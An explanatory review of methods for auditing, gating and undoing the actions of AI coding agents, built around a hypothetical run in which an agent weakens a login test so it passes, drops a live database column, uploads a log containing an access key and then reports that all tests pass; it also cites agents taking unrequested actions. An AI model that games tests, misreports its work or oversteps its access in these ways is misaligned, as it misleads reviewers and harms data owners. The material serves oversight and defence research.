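edit to the test → *produces* → weakened test ← *uses* ← final test run → *supports* → "all tests pass"

A reviewer who follows the links back from the claim soon finds that the agent edited the test itself. The claim is true, but it is no longer evidence that the application refuses locked accounts.

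A less dramatic and perhaps more typical example in the paper involves an agent running GPT-5.5. It added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, that finds a shortest path through a series of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library's other functions treat missing points, added a guard for that case and a test for the guard, and ran the tests again. The final diff contains a single function, and in its final message the agent reports a single passing run. The graph shows both stages and which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see how much of the agent's claim the evidence supports.

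Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model building the graph can produce groups and links that are incomplete, unstable or wrong, and their tool keeps the original records available for checking. The events Codex passes to outside programs may also omit some tool activity, so their tool treats the saved transcript as the fuller source. The paper demonstrates the method on two sessions and does not measure whether reviewers who use it find more errors.

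Starting from claims has another weakness, which matters more in the login test. The agent claimed nothing about the database or the key, so a reviewer can follow every link back from "all tests pass" and never reach the migration or the upload. To find them, the reviewer has to go through the actions and check what each one changed.

Wang and colleagues describe this difference formally. Their full execution graph has nodes for artefacts, such as files, outputs and claims, and for events, such as tool calls, joined by nine kinds of link. Some links record procedure or cause, for example that a call used a file or that an error triggered a call. Others concern content, recording that one text supports, contradicts, invalidates or derives from another. The evidence view is a reduced graph that keeps only the links about content. It adds a "candidate" link where content may have flowed from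 an artefact to a claim but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim.

The two runs that ended in the same diff would look the same in the evidence view if both analysis tools took only the name of the error log as input. The error log and the diagnosis may both have contributed to the final message, so the view has a candidate link for each. But it omits the tool calls, so it doesn't show that one of the tools was on somebody else's server. The evidence view helps check whether "all tests pass" has support, but finding the leak requires the full graph.

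Some links in the full graph are more trustworthy than others. A harness can log which file a call used, but deciding whether a test result supports a claim takes judgement, however detailed the log is. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence still, because a model can cite something it did not use. Finding out whether one step depended on another usually requires an experiment.

### Replaying the run

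An auditor can run that experiment by replaying the log. In the simplest form of replay, the auditor takes the version of the project from just before the run, applies the logged edits in order and compares the result with the delivered files. The auditor then repeats the logged commands and compares their output with the recorded output. If the files match, the log is enough to explain them. In the login test, the edits alone would reproduce the source files and the weakened test, but not the new entry in the dependency list. The installation command wrote that entry, so the auditor has to repeat that command as well.

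An auditor can check the claim that all tests pass by replaying the run without one step. If the auditor keeps the two source edits but omits the edit to the test, the login test fails. This shows that the passing result depended on the weaker test, whereas the log alone shows only that the test was weakened before it passed. Wang and colleagues would therefore fund replay before more detailed logs, since extra detail cannot establish this kind of dependence. Replay could still be expensive, because each suspected dependence needs its own replay.

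Rerunning the logged commands may produce different output for harmless reasons. The output can depend on things outside the record, such as how long a test took, which package versions were installed, or what a remote service returned. A match does not prove that the log is genuine either, since a forger could run a more innocent series of commands that produces the same files and submit that log instead.

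The harmful acts in the login test are the least suitable for replay. Repeating the migration on the live database could cause new damage, and repeating the upload would send the key out again. An auditor would have to work in an isolated copy without real passwords or network access. There the auditor could see what the migration script does to a database like the original, but the upload would fail.

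Repeating the recorded commands also does not show why the agent chose them. To learn whether the agent would have uploaded the error log if one message had been different, the auditor has to change that message and query the model again, probably many times, because its answers vary.

### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance after somebody has copied it into a report or a ticket. For such cases, Nian and colleagues present results from implicit execution tracing, a method from another paper with some of the same authors. The method slightly biases each agent's word choices according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can move a window along the text, score each stretch against them, and look for places where the best match changes from one agent to another.

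In experiments with four to six cooperating agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones at 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods.

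The second result is hard to interpret. If the score is the share of correct answers, random guessing among four to six equally likely agents would score 17% to 25%. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than that, so the comparison with them is more informative than the percentage.

In either case, the method can recover who wrote which text and in what order, but not what anyone did. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot check rules or repair an altered record. It also works only if someone built the signal into the agents beforehand. In the login test, which has one agent, the method could confirm that the agent wrote the final message but would reveal nothing about the migration or the key.

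### The price of a full record

Nian and colleagues argue that such records will still be needed even if models become better behaved, because many failures come from the tools, services and approvals around a model. In the migration, for example, even a well-behaved agent could have run a script from the repository that unexpectedly connected to the live database.

Privacy is a more serious objection. If the agent displayed the error log before sending it, a full record of the run contains a second copy of the access key. The record may also hold customer data, confidential documents or passwords, so a team that keeps better logs also has more to protect. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting sensitive parts, or storing a hash in place of the text. An auditor could use a hash of the uploaded file to confirm which file the agent sent, if somebody still has the file.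 The hash alone would not show whether the file contained a key.

Wang and colleagues see a direct conflict here, since removing sensitive material can remove what an auditor needs to check. They raise the possibility of protecting only the record's structure (its nodes, links and order), so that an auditor can detect deletions and rearrangements without reading the contents. In the login test, this could show that nobody had removed the upload from the record, but the auditor would need to read the contents to discover that the file included a key.

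## The view that checks must come before the action

A complete, untampered log of the login test would show an auditor which database the migration changed and which file the agent uploaded, but by then the column would be gone and the access key would be on somebody else's server. People who favour checks before the action therefore argue that effort should go into checking tool calls after the agent requests them and before the harness carries them out. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) calls logging after the event "completely insufficient" for autonomous systems in finance, healthcare and defence, and proposes suspending any irreversible action until a person approves it.

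In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible system must estimate the risk of a run while it is under way and be able to interrupt it. Their reason is that agents routinely take irreversible actions. Provenance, by which they mean a record of which component, and which person or company behind it, contributed to an outcome, can only help investigate the harm if it becomes available afterwards. By then it is too late to support interception or recovery.

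The point about interception is true almost by definition. The point about recovery is too strong, since the owners can learn which key to cancel from a log that names the uploaded file. The conclusion also doesn't quite follow. Something has to happen before an irreversible act, but it doesn't have to be an estimate of risk based on provenance. For example, the migration would have failed if the agent's machine had held no password for the live database.

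Most research on securing agents' actions concentrates on the time before or during the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers into 17 categories. In the categories that mainly propose a mechanism, 16 papers concern checks before or during an action and one concerns checks afterwards. The imbalance may partly result from the search terms, which included "sandbox" and "access control".

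### Limits, approvals and automatic tests

The simplest check before the action limits what the agent can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three limits as mandatory: no network connections except to approved places, no writing outside the project's folder, and no changes to the agent's own configuration files. It also recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's environment. In the login test, the network limit would have stopped the upload unless the analysis service was on the approved list. It would also have stopped the migration from reaching the live database unless that database was on the list.

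NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. A program that inspects tool calls can read a command and its arguments, but it can't monitor what happens once that command starts another program. A limit in the operating system applies to every process in the sandbox, the confined environment in which the agent works. This matters for the migration because the command names a script, and the script determines which database is used. However, such limits are crude. If the analysis service is on the approved list, the network limit allows uploads to it whether or not they contain a key.

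A second kind of check is approval, in which the harness pauses and asks a person whether to allow one action. Products differ in what they ask about. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) reports that Google's agent Jules asks the user to approve a plan before it starts, while the coding agent Cline lets users set the approval policy for each tool. A person can apply knowledge that no rule contains, but only to what the request shows. A developer who reads "run the migration script" will probably agree, but might refuse if the request also named the live database.

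The third kind is an automatic test of the proposed call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains why this test must cover the arguments as well as the tool's name. On Kubernetes, a system for running services on many machines, a command that sets how many copies of a service run can set the number to zero, which switches the service off. The paper therefore proposes a gateway that sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the arguments to a separate program for a decision.

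### Can the call work?

An automatic test can compare a call with the facts or with a rule. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a test of the first sort. The command `python reproduce.py`, for example, assumes that a file with that name exists in the current folder. The paper calls it hallucinated tool use when an assumption of this kind is false. In slightly simpler notation:

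H(a, s) = { p ∈ P(a) : p is false in s }

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the state of the workspace just before it, and P(a) is the set of things the action assumes. StateMirror flags the action if H(a, s) is not empty.

Suppose the agent proposes a script with the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror parses the script without running it and extracts the assumptions that a module called `dvc` is available and that it offers a symbol (a named function, class or variable) called `DVC`. It then reads the module's files, finds the module but not the symbol, and returns a warning that describes the mismatch. Other probes check whether files and folders exist, whether a requested test exists, and whether a tool accepts the given arguments, and no step in the process uses a language model.

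Annotators labelled 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agents and judged 1,401 of them hallucinated. The table compares StateMirror with the best of three language models that judged the same actions, and with a crude method that flags every assumption without checking any. Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
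|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.50 ms |
| Best language model (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.73 s |
| Flag every assumption | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

The crude method beats the language model on F1 because more than half of the actions in this set were bad. In the same researchers' larger collection of runs, only about 8% of calls were bad, so the precision in the table may not hold in ordinary use. A live trial is more reassuring, since 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings preceded an immediate failure. Recall is weaker, falling to 0.532 on runs that solved their task, mainly because more of the errors involved temporary files or properties that exist only while a program runs. The evaluation also covers only Python.

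Shan and colleagues measured the effect of blocking by replaying 79 runs up to the flagged call and then letting the agent continue with StateMirror switched on. Average time fell by 15.8% and the number of tokens by 11.8% compared with the original runs. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks in both cases. The saving is useful, but the result comes from one model in one harness.

StateMirror blocks a call only if the false assumption is necessary for it, and lets the call through when a probe is inconclusive. That is sensible for a tool meant to save time, since a wrong block is worse than a missed warning. For a check meant to prevent harm, a missed warning is usually worse, so NVIDIA's guidance is to refuse anything outside the agreed limits unless a person approves it.

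More basically, StateMirror would not have helped in the login test because most of the calls it stops would have failed anyway. In that test, every assumption behind the call was true. The migration script existed, the modules it needed were installed and the database accepted the password, so the call succeeded, and its success caused the harm.

### Does a rule allow the call?

Aegis, the gate for tool calls mentioned earlier, extracts the text in a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies rules that its owner can configure. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The Aegis paper, as relayed by Nian and colleagues, reports that the gate blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. On 500 harmless calls, it reports six false positives (1.2%) and a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

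The delay is negligible, at about two and a half seconds over a run of 300 calls. False positives are more of a nuisance, because a run of that length would produce three or four at the test's rate. A coding agent could trigger more, since the harmless calls in the test were database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing. Installing a package or changing a database's structure may look more like an attack.

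The 48 attacks are harder to interpret because they were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so the result doesn't support a confidence interval for the share of attacks blocked. If they were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet, the 95% interval would run from about 93% to 100%. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes its own scripted cases as "not independent samples from an attack population". A perfect score on a curated set shows that a gate handles the cases its makers thought of, and does so in time, but not how often it would meet other cases.

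*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) shows how a filter's score can depend on whether its rules were fitted to the test attacks. Its filter for coding agents blocked 124 of 132 attacks before any rules were fitted to them, and all 132 after five rules were added. It denied none of 120 harmless calls in either round. The first result is the better guide to new attacks, although the same project built both the attacks and the filter.

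This is a general weakness of the field. Rashidi finds that every paper on isolation or access control in the survey reports results against attacks its own authors constructed. None compares an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark, so a team that can adopt only one has little evidence for choosing between them. Nian and colleagues claim only that Aegis shows a gate of this kind is feasible, and their figures support this.

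### Habit, sequences and lost work

Approval works as a check only if people read what they approve. NVIDIA warns that developers who face constant requests may get used to approving risky actions without reviewing them, though its guidance gives no measurements of this. The usual response is to ask less often. NVIDIA suggests letting the agent read and write freely in its own workspace, permitting a few specific operations outside it, and blocking access to the most critical files even if a user approves it. A person then decides only the remaining cases. However, NVIDIA also wants a new approval each time an action would cross these limits, so requests will stay infrequent only if ordinary work seldom crosses them.

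Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that arises from a combination of them. Reading an error log is harmless, and a request to a diagnostic service usually is too, but together they disclosed the key. One remedy is a rule about order. Nian and colleagues give the example of forbidding any outside network call after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless the sensitive parts have been removed. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists research on such restrictions, along with TraceSafe, which tests safeguards on whole sequences of calls. To enforce a rule about order, the gate has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. The audit also depends on the gate, because an auditor may later want to know why it blocked one call and allowed another.

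Hu and colleagues try to judge sequences without writing a rule for each. They trained monitors on records of past runs to estimate, from the steps so far, whether a run would fail. On four benchmarks the monitors did substantially better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, an early return to the homepage was a strong warning sign about a quarter of the way through. The experiments are preliminary, and the monitors learned to predict failed tasks, not harm. The login test would be a difficult case for them because the agent did its damage in a run that ended with all tests passing.

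Checks before the action can also block useful work. In the experiment with 132 attacks, a language model acting as judge also blocked every attack, but it denied 98.3% of the harmless calls, too many for anyone to work with. StateMirror avoids this problem because it mostly stops calls that had no chance of success, but a gate against harmful actions has to stop some calls that would have worked. A related complaint is that recording provenance adds overhead and slows deployment. Hu and colleagues respond, citing research on self-driving cars, that lack of trust holds agents back more than overhead does. That may be true of organisations deciding whether to adopt agents, but it doesn't show how many wrong refusals a developer will tolerate before switching the gate off.

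Even a gate that applies its rules perfectly can determine only whether they permit an action, not whether the user wanted it. Rashidi describes a benchmark of harmless tasks in which researchers counted actions that nobody had requested. When they removed the explicit statement of scope from the prompt, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents had permission for all of these actions, so a permissions check would not have blocked them.

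A correct decision can also go out of date. If a gate approves a command after reading a file, and the file changes before the command runs, the approval is based on contents the file no longer has. Checking again immediately before the command runs leaves less time for such a change.

### Separating a change from its effect

A pull request avoids much of the conflict between checking before and checking after, because the review happens after the agent runs but before its change is merged. The reviewer sees the finished change and the test results, which is far more information than a gate has when it checks one proposed command.

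Koch builds a general scheme on this separation. An agent's output is only a candidate, and it needs separate authority to take effect. Evidence counts only if it concerns the exact version under review, so a test result for yesterday's commit (a saved version of the code) does not support today's. Each source of evidence can establish only certain claims, so a passing unit test, for example, cannot show that a person with the right authority approved the change. A passing result does not cancel a failing one for the same claim. The system checks authority again immediately before the merge or deployment, in case the code, the rules or the approval has changed since the review.

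The scheme also distinguishes between whether an action is eligible to run, whether it ran, and whether its result is acceptable. An authorised deployment may fail halfway or time out with its outcome unclear, so someone still has to check afterwards what happened. Koch presents this as a design with reference code and claims no evidence from production use.

Other actions can be reviewed in the same way before they run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends giving the agent a "propose" version of every tool that acts. Most changes to running systems would then go through a repository, and a separate program would apply them, with a history and a way to roll them back. With this setup, the agent in the login test would have added the migration to its pull request without running it on the live database. The diff would have shown the column's deletion, and a reviewer could have objected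 before any data was lost.

The upload fits this pattern less well. The agent sent the error log because it needed a diagnosis to continue, and a review at the end of the run would have come too late. Installing a package to run the tests raises the same problem. When an agent needs the result of an action immediately, the action has to be approved or blocked during the run, by a preset limit, an automatic test or a person willing to be interrupted.

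## The view that actions should be made reversible and checked afterwards

Supporters of reversible actions would let the agent work without interruption wherever somebody can undo what it does, and have a person judge the result, because the result can show problems that might not be apparent from the agent's request to act. After a migration script runs, for example, a developer can compare the database with its earlier structure and see that a column is missing. This approach also suits actions whose results the agent needs immediately.

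### GoEx and its two devices

GoEx, a program that carries out actions a language model has chosen, is an early version of the idea for such models. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, call the approach "post-facto validation", in which a person judges an action's result rather than the proposed action. They compare it to tasting a cake, which is probably a better test than checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be preferable for something like an audit report.

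The first method is to undo the action. GoEx either picks a reverse action from a list that developers have prepared or asks the model to write one. For databases, it offers "reversal" and "versioning". In reversal, the model writes a second operation meant to cancel the first, and GoEx tests the pair on a small mock database that the model also writes. In versioning, GoEx leaves the database transaction open until the user commits or cancels the change. Versioning guarantees that the user can cancel the change before committing it, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish.

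Versioning also lets the user check changes after execution but before they take effect, much as a reviewer does with a pull request. With reversal, the changes take effect first, so other people and programs may already have acted on the changed data by the time the user checks it.

The second device, damage confinement, is for actions that cannot be undone. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the model access to a bank account. The prototype searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials. This limit is set before the action, so even GoEx relies on prior checks for anything it cannot reverse.

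GoEx is less convincing on reversals that the model writes. It records whether each new reversal worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". One failed reversal does little harm after an edit to a test file, but it is enough to lose a database column permanently.

### When an action is reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines the terms more exactly. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that

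exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id

An action *a* is reversible if running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the outside world as it was. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is prohibitive. The scheme follows the saga pattern, a 1987 method for handling long database transactions.

The definition does not say when anyone can actually carry out the inverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

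1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in an accessible history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup can meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but after a leak it can do nothing about the third.

Whether an action meets the conditions depends on the situation as well as the tool. In the same study's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Judgements about the same tool can also differ. When one author rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft labels, and 67 of the others placed the tool in a class that is harder to undo than the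 one in the draft label.

### What each method can restore

A **file snapshot** is a copy that the system makes before the agent changes a file. Putting it back restores the earlier state without loss if the copy includes every affected file and nobody has changed those files since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where somebody had changed them. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later work every time. A more cautious program, which restored only files unchanged since the agent's edit, kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs. It left the file alone when both edits had changed the same line. The tests used only four small variants of a text file, so they show that these failures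 can happen but not how often they do.

**Version control** saves successive versions of a project as commits. Git can restore any committed file, but it does not track files outside the project's folder, so GoEx confines the model to that folder. The person undoing a change also has to name the right commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

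A **database transaction** groups operations so that the database applies all of them or none. A rollback can restore the earlier state only before the transaction is committed. The SQLite tool in Waghmare and Sufi's tests commits each update before returning a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. The update could still be reversed using a saved copy of the old value, provided the row had not changed again. Another test shows why matching the old state is a poor measure of success. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also erased a row that somebody had added since.

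With a **staged copy**, the agent works on a copy of the real system, and a person or program later decides which changes to apply to the original. Discarding the copy leaves the original as it was if every change went to the copy. A staged copy of a production database therefore needs its own password and must have no route to the live database. Otherwise, a script like the one in the login test may still connect to the original.

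Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, apply staging to a computer's files. Their system, YoloFS, is part of the operating system, so it also holds back changes made by shell commands until the user commits them. It can show the agent which files a command affected. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the agent's goal, so the agent left them in place, but they were still staged and the user could reject them. However, a filesystem cannot stage a change to a database on another machine or take back a network request.

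*Cordon* also covers outgoing messages and requests, which it holds in an "outbox" while local changes go to a staged copy. It releases both only after checking the task as a whole. Cancelling the local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 checks, though these tests used only five scripted failures. If Cordon cannot stage a tool's changes, it blocks the tool or records that it cannot roll back the action. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a task commits only if the result meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

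Compensating actions work only if somebody has decided what end state is acceptable and the cost is bounded. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use such actions or other reversals. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent. Reverse order makes sense because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a table and then a report that reads from it, the report has to be deleted before the table.

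All of this assumes that a correct compensating action is available. *EvoUndo* (2026) notes that when a model writes the change, the right recovery procedure may be unknown or depend on the state at the time, so the procedure also needs checking. Some losses are outside any such scheme. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes financial bonds to cover the losses that remain after compensation, but it excludes public leaks and stolen data and requires strict advance approval for actions that risk them.

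### Restoring the agent without restoring the world

A harness can always return an agent to an earlier point by truncating the text it sends to the model. This doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world, and it may not correct the agent either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, and most of the tasks involved answering research questions, so the proportions may differ for coding. But a coding agent that is returned to the point before a bad migration, with no record of what went wrong, could easily run it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) is designed to avoid this by restoring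 the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of the earlier attempts.

Repeated actions are a particular problem when they reach other services. An ordinary program can attach the same key to every retry so that a payment service recognises duplicates. A language model writes the request again and may word it differently, so a key derived from the first version may not match. After a crash, Cordon resends a dispatched message only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through.

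### What current checkpoint features restore

Several coding agents have a simpler form of undo, usually called a checkpoint, which saves the state of the work at intervals. The table compares the current documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code, Kiro (*Checkpoints and rewind*), and Replit (*Checkpoints and Rollbacks*). Kiro is a coding agent that runs in an editor or terminal, and Replit is an online service for building and hosting applications.

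| Agent | What a restore brings back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that Claude changed with its editing tools, and the conversation if the user chooses | Changes by shell commands, edits by most subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and files that are symbolic or hard links |
| Kiro | Files that the agent changed with its built-in tools, and the conversation | Changes by shell commands and by tools connected through MCP, a common protocol for outside tools |
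| Replit | Project files, installed packages, configuration and the conversation; the development database only if the user selects it | The production database, which needs a separate restore to an earlier moment |

According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the company's toolkit for building agents tracks changes made by three tools: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. In Kiro, if a developer edits a file after it has been saved to a checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint erases her changes, much as in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

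Tabnine's command-line agent makes no checkpoint for shell commands. It also makes none when the user has switched on automatic approval, because it makes checkpoints only when it pauses for approval. This is awkward because users who no longer check actions beforehand most need a way to undo them.

The gap for shell commands is partly a design choice. Salesforce's Agentforce coding agent creates a checkpoint after every tool use, including shell commands, in a Git repository separate from the developer's own. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that its agent, OpenDev, adopted a similar method because its original undo log covered only the agent's own file tools. The log missed, for example, the changes that `npm install` makes to a project's list of exact package versions. OpenDev now saves the project with `git add .` at every step that modifies files.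 By default, however, that command skips files that Git is set to ignore, which in JavaScript projects usually include the installed packages.

Undoing an agent's changes also depends on somebody noticing the damage in time. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports where they could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83% involved a user who noticed immediately. That figure probably overstates how often users notice right away, since people rarely report damage they have not discovered.

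Much of reversibility's appeal is that it should reduce interruptions, but the size of that reduction is less clear. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary setup and matched its 99% success rate. But when Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, saving the earlier state reduced the number of approval requests only from 1,904 to 1,903. Their simulated copies covered only additions to private files, which were rare in those runs. Coding agents spend far more of their time on files, so the YoloFS result is probably the better guide for them, at least until they use a database or a network.

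### Why audit and rollback fail together

To correct an agent's mistake afterwards, someone has to find out what the agent did and have a way to reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, argues that audit and rollback "co-fail" because both depend on data saved earlier. An auditor needs origin data, which shows what information or instruction led to an action. Repair needs a recovery handle, such as a transaction number or a copy of the old value, which is saved with the action and lets a person or program find and reverse the action's effects. If the system saves neither when the agent acts, the auditor can inspect the current state but cannot trace what led to it, and nobody knows which changes to reverse.

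In the login test, the auditor and the database's owner could use the same log entry for the migration if the entry included the instruction that prompted the migration, the name of the database, the time, and where a copy of the column was saved.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found 269 that deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing its use and only 27 with any kind of rollback. Those 27 cover three different tasks: reverting the agent's stored facts, compensating for a partly finished workflow and, least often, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

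The counts describe research on agents' memory, not the systems that companies run, and many databases have backups regardless of what an agent records. Rollback is also possible without audit, and vice versa. A nightly backup may restore the column even if nobody knows what deleted it. Someone could identify the uploaded key from a perfect log and still have no way to get it back. The argument is most persuasive for changes that only the agent's own program could have recorded.

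### The login test, act by act

| Act | Can somebody undo it? | What it takes, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edits two source files | Yes | A checkpoint or Git, with care for any later edits |
| Weakens a test | Yes | The same |
| Installs a package | In part | Git restores the list of dependencies and a clean installation replaces the package's files; anything its code changed elsewhere needs a snapshot of the machine |
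| Deletes a column from the live database | Only with a saved copy of the data | Without a copy the data is gone; failed logins in the meantime are permanent either way |
| Uploads a log with an access key | No, only compensate | A new key stops further use of the old one; the disclosure is permanent |
| Reports that all tests pass | No, only compensate | A correction; it does not reverse decisions that people have already made |

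Even if the column is "restorable", restoring it can take a lot of work. Returning the whole database to its state before the migration would also erase every account and order customers have created since. The owner would do better to load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the missing column, matching rows by their identifiers. The backup would have no values for accounts created after it was made.

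A developer who used Claude Code's rewind would get back the two source files and the original test if the agent had changed them with its editing tools. The new entry in the dependency list would remain because a shell command wrote it, and the damage to the database would remain too. If she also rewound the conversation, the agent's context would no longer include the migration, but the column would still be missing.

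Running the migration on a staged copy of the database could have saved the column. An outbox like Cordon's could hold back the error log, but then the agent would get no outside diagnosis. Someone would have to allow the upload and accept that it can't be undone, remove the key from the log before uploading it, or have the agent look for the error without outside help.

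## How many defects are found by checking the finished code

Somebody has to notice a bad change before it can be undone, and most people look first at the delivered code. How much they find there is hard to measure, because calculating recall, the share of known problems that a check finds, requires a complete list of the problems, and nobody has one for real software. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and their results differ partly because they choose different ones. These include a reference solution to compare the code with, extra tests, the judgement of a project's maintainers, and a search for one kind of defect that is easy to confirm.

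### Review with and without the record of the run

Luo and colleagues compared reviews of the same code with and without the agent's trajectory. Three coding agents, running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with a reference solution that the agents never saw and listed what a reviewer should object to, which gave 882 reference comments.

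GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex and separately in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, then reviewed all the implementations without access to the reference solutions, the reference comments or the hidden tests. The table gives the mean recall across the six configurations (three sets of code, each reviewed in both programs). The last column covers only the 51 comments that explain why an implementation failed the benchmark's tests.

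| What the reviewer had besides the diff and repository | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments that explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported |
| The trajectory, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.08% | 32.49% |
| Parts of the trajectory that the reviewer selected first | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| The user's and agent's messages, without tool calls or results | 29.03% | 30.81% |
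| An evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% |

The reviewing agent makes an evidence-linked map by reading the trajectory before the code and listing facts and questions, each with a reference to the event it came from. Each question includes a place in the code, an input that might break it and a short check. The agent then runs up to ten of these checks and makes a separate pass through the code.

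Giving reviewers the whole trajectory without organising it helped in only four of the six configurations. On GPT-5.6 Sol's code, it reduced recall by two comments out of 185 in one program and by one in the other. One likely reason for the small benefit is that the reviewers' tool calls returned only about 10% of the trajectory text. The organised versions did better on average, but the map was the most expensive, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 per review compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Reviews with only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and came close to the map on all comments, but not on those that explained a failure.

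### What the record added in one review

One task was to add "partial structuring" to cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data, such as a dictionary, into typed objects. Partial structuring keeps the valid fields when others cannot be converted. Developers can also register a hook, a function that cattrs must call whenever it builds an object of a certain type.

At step 8 of its run, the agent wrote that it would add a separate conversion path and that this path would still use the registered hooks. The reviewer took that statement as something to check. It registered a hook for a type called `Inner` that ignores its input and always returns an object containing 999, then tried both paths:

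```python
c.structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)                # Inner(999)
c.partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner).value  # Inner(1)
```

The old code path called the hook. The new one skipped it and converted the text "1" to a number, which looks correct unless you know the hook exists.

The agent's message revealed an assumption that turned out to be false, but not the defect itself. Running the finished code proved the defect, and a reviewer with only the diff could have written the same check if they had thought of hooks. In a second example, from the web framework FastAPI, the agent had already fixed one bug in how the code chose which nested setting takes priority, and its 11 targeted tests passed. In the map, this history became a question about deeper nesting, and a check then found that the code treated an unset option as if someone had switched it off.

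In both examples the defect was in the code itself, and the record helped the reviewer search for it. This is a smaller benefit than revealing a leaked key or a dropped column, which the study was not designed to measure.

### Why these percentages are not defect rates

The reference comments are synthetic, and some may describe harmless differences because a reference solution is only one acceptable design, so we can't conclude that a review of the diff misses 77% of defects. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on 100 pull requests written by people, where it recovered about 81% of 126 comments made by human reviewers. This is encouraging, but the task was easier because the later version of each pull request was a revision made after the reviewers commented, so the differences between versions were likely to reflect those comments. A DeepSWE solution is written independently of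 the agent's code and can differ from it for many other reasons.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every line would score very well. The study does not report precision, because an unmatched comment may still be correct, and nobody checked how many of the unmatched comments were worth reading. Across the six configurations, reviews with the map produced 1,994 candidate comments and reviews of the diff alone produced 1,945, so the higher recall did not come from commenting much more.

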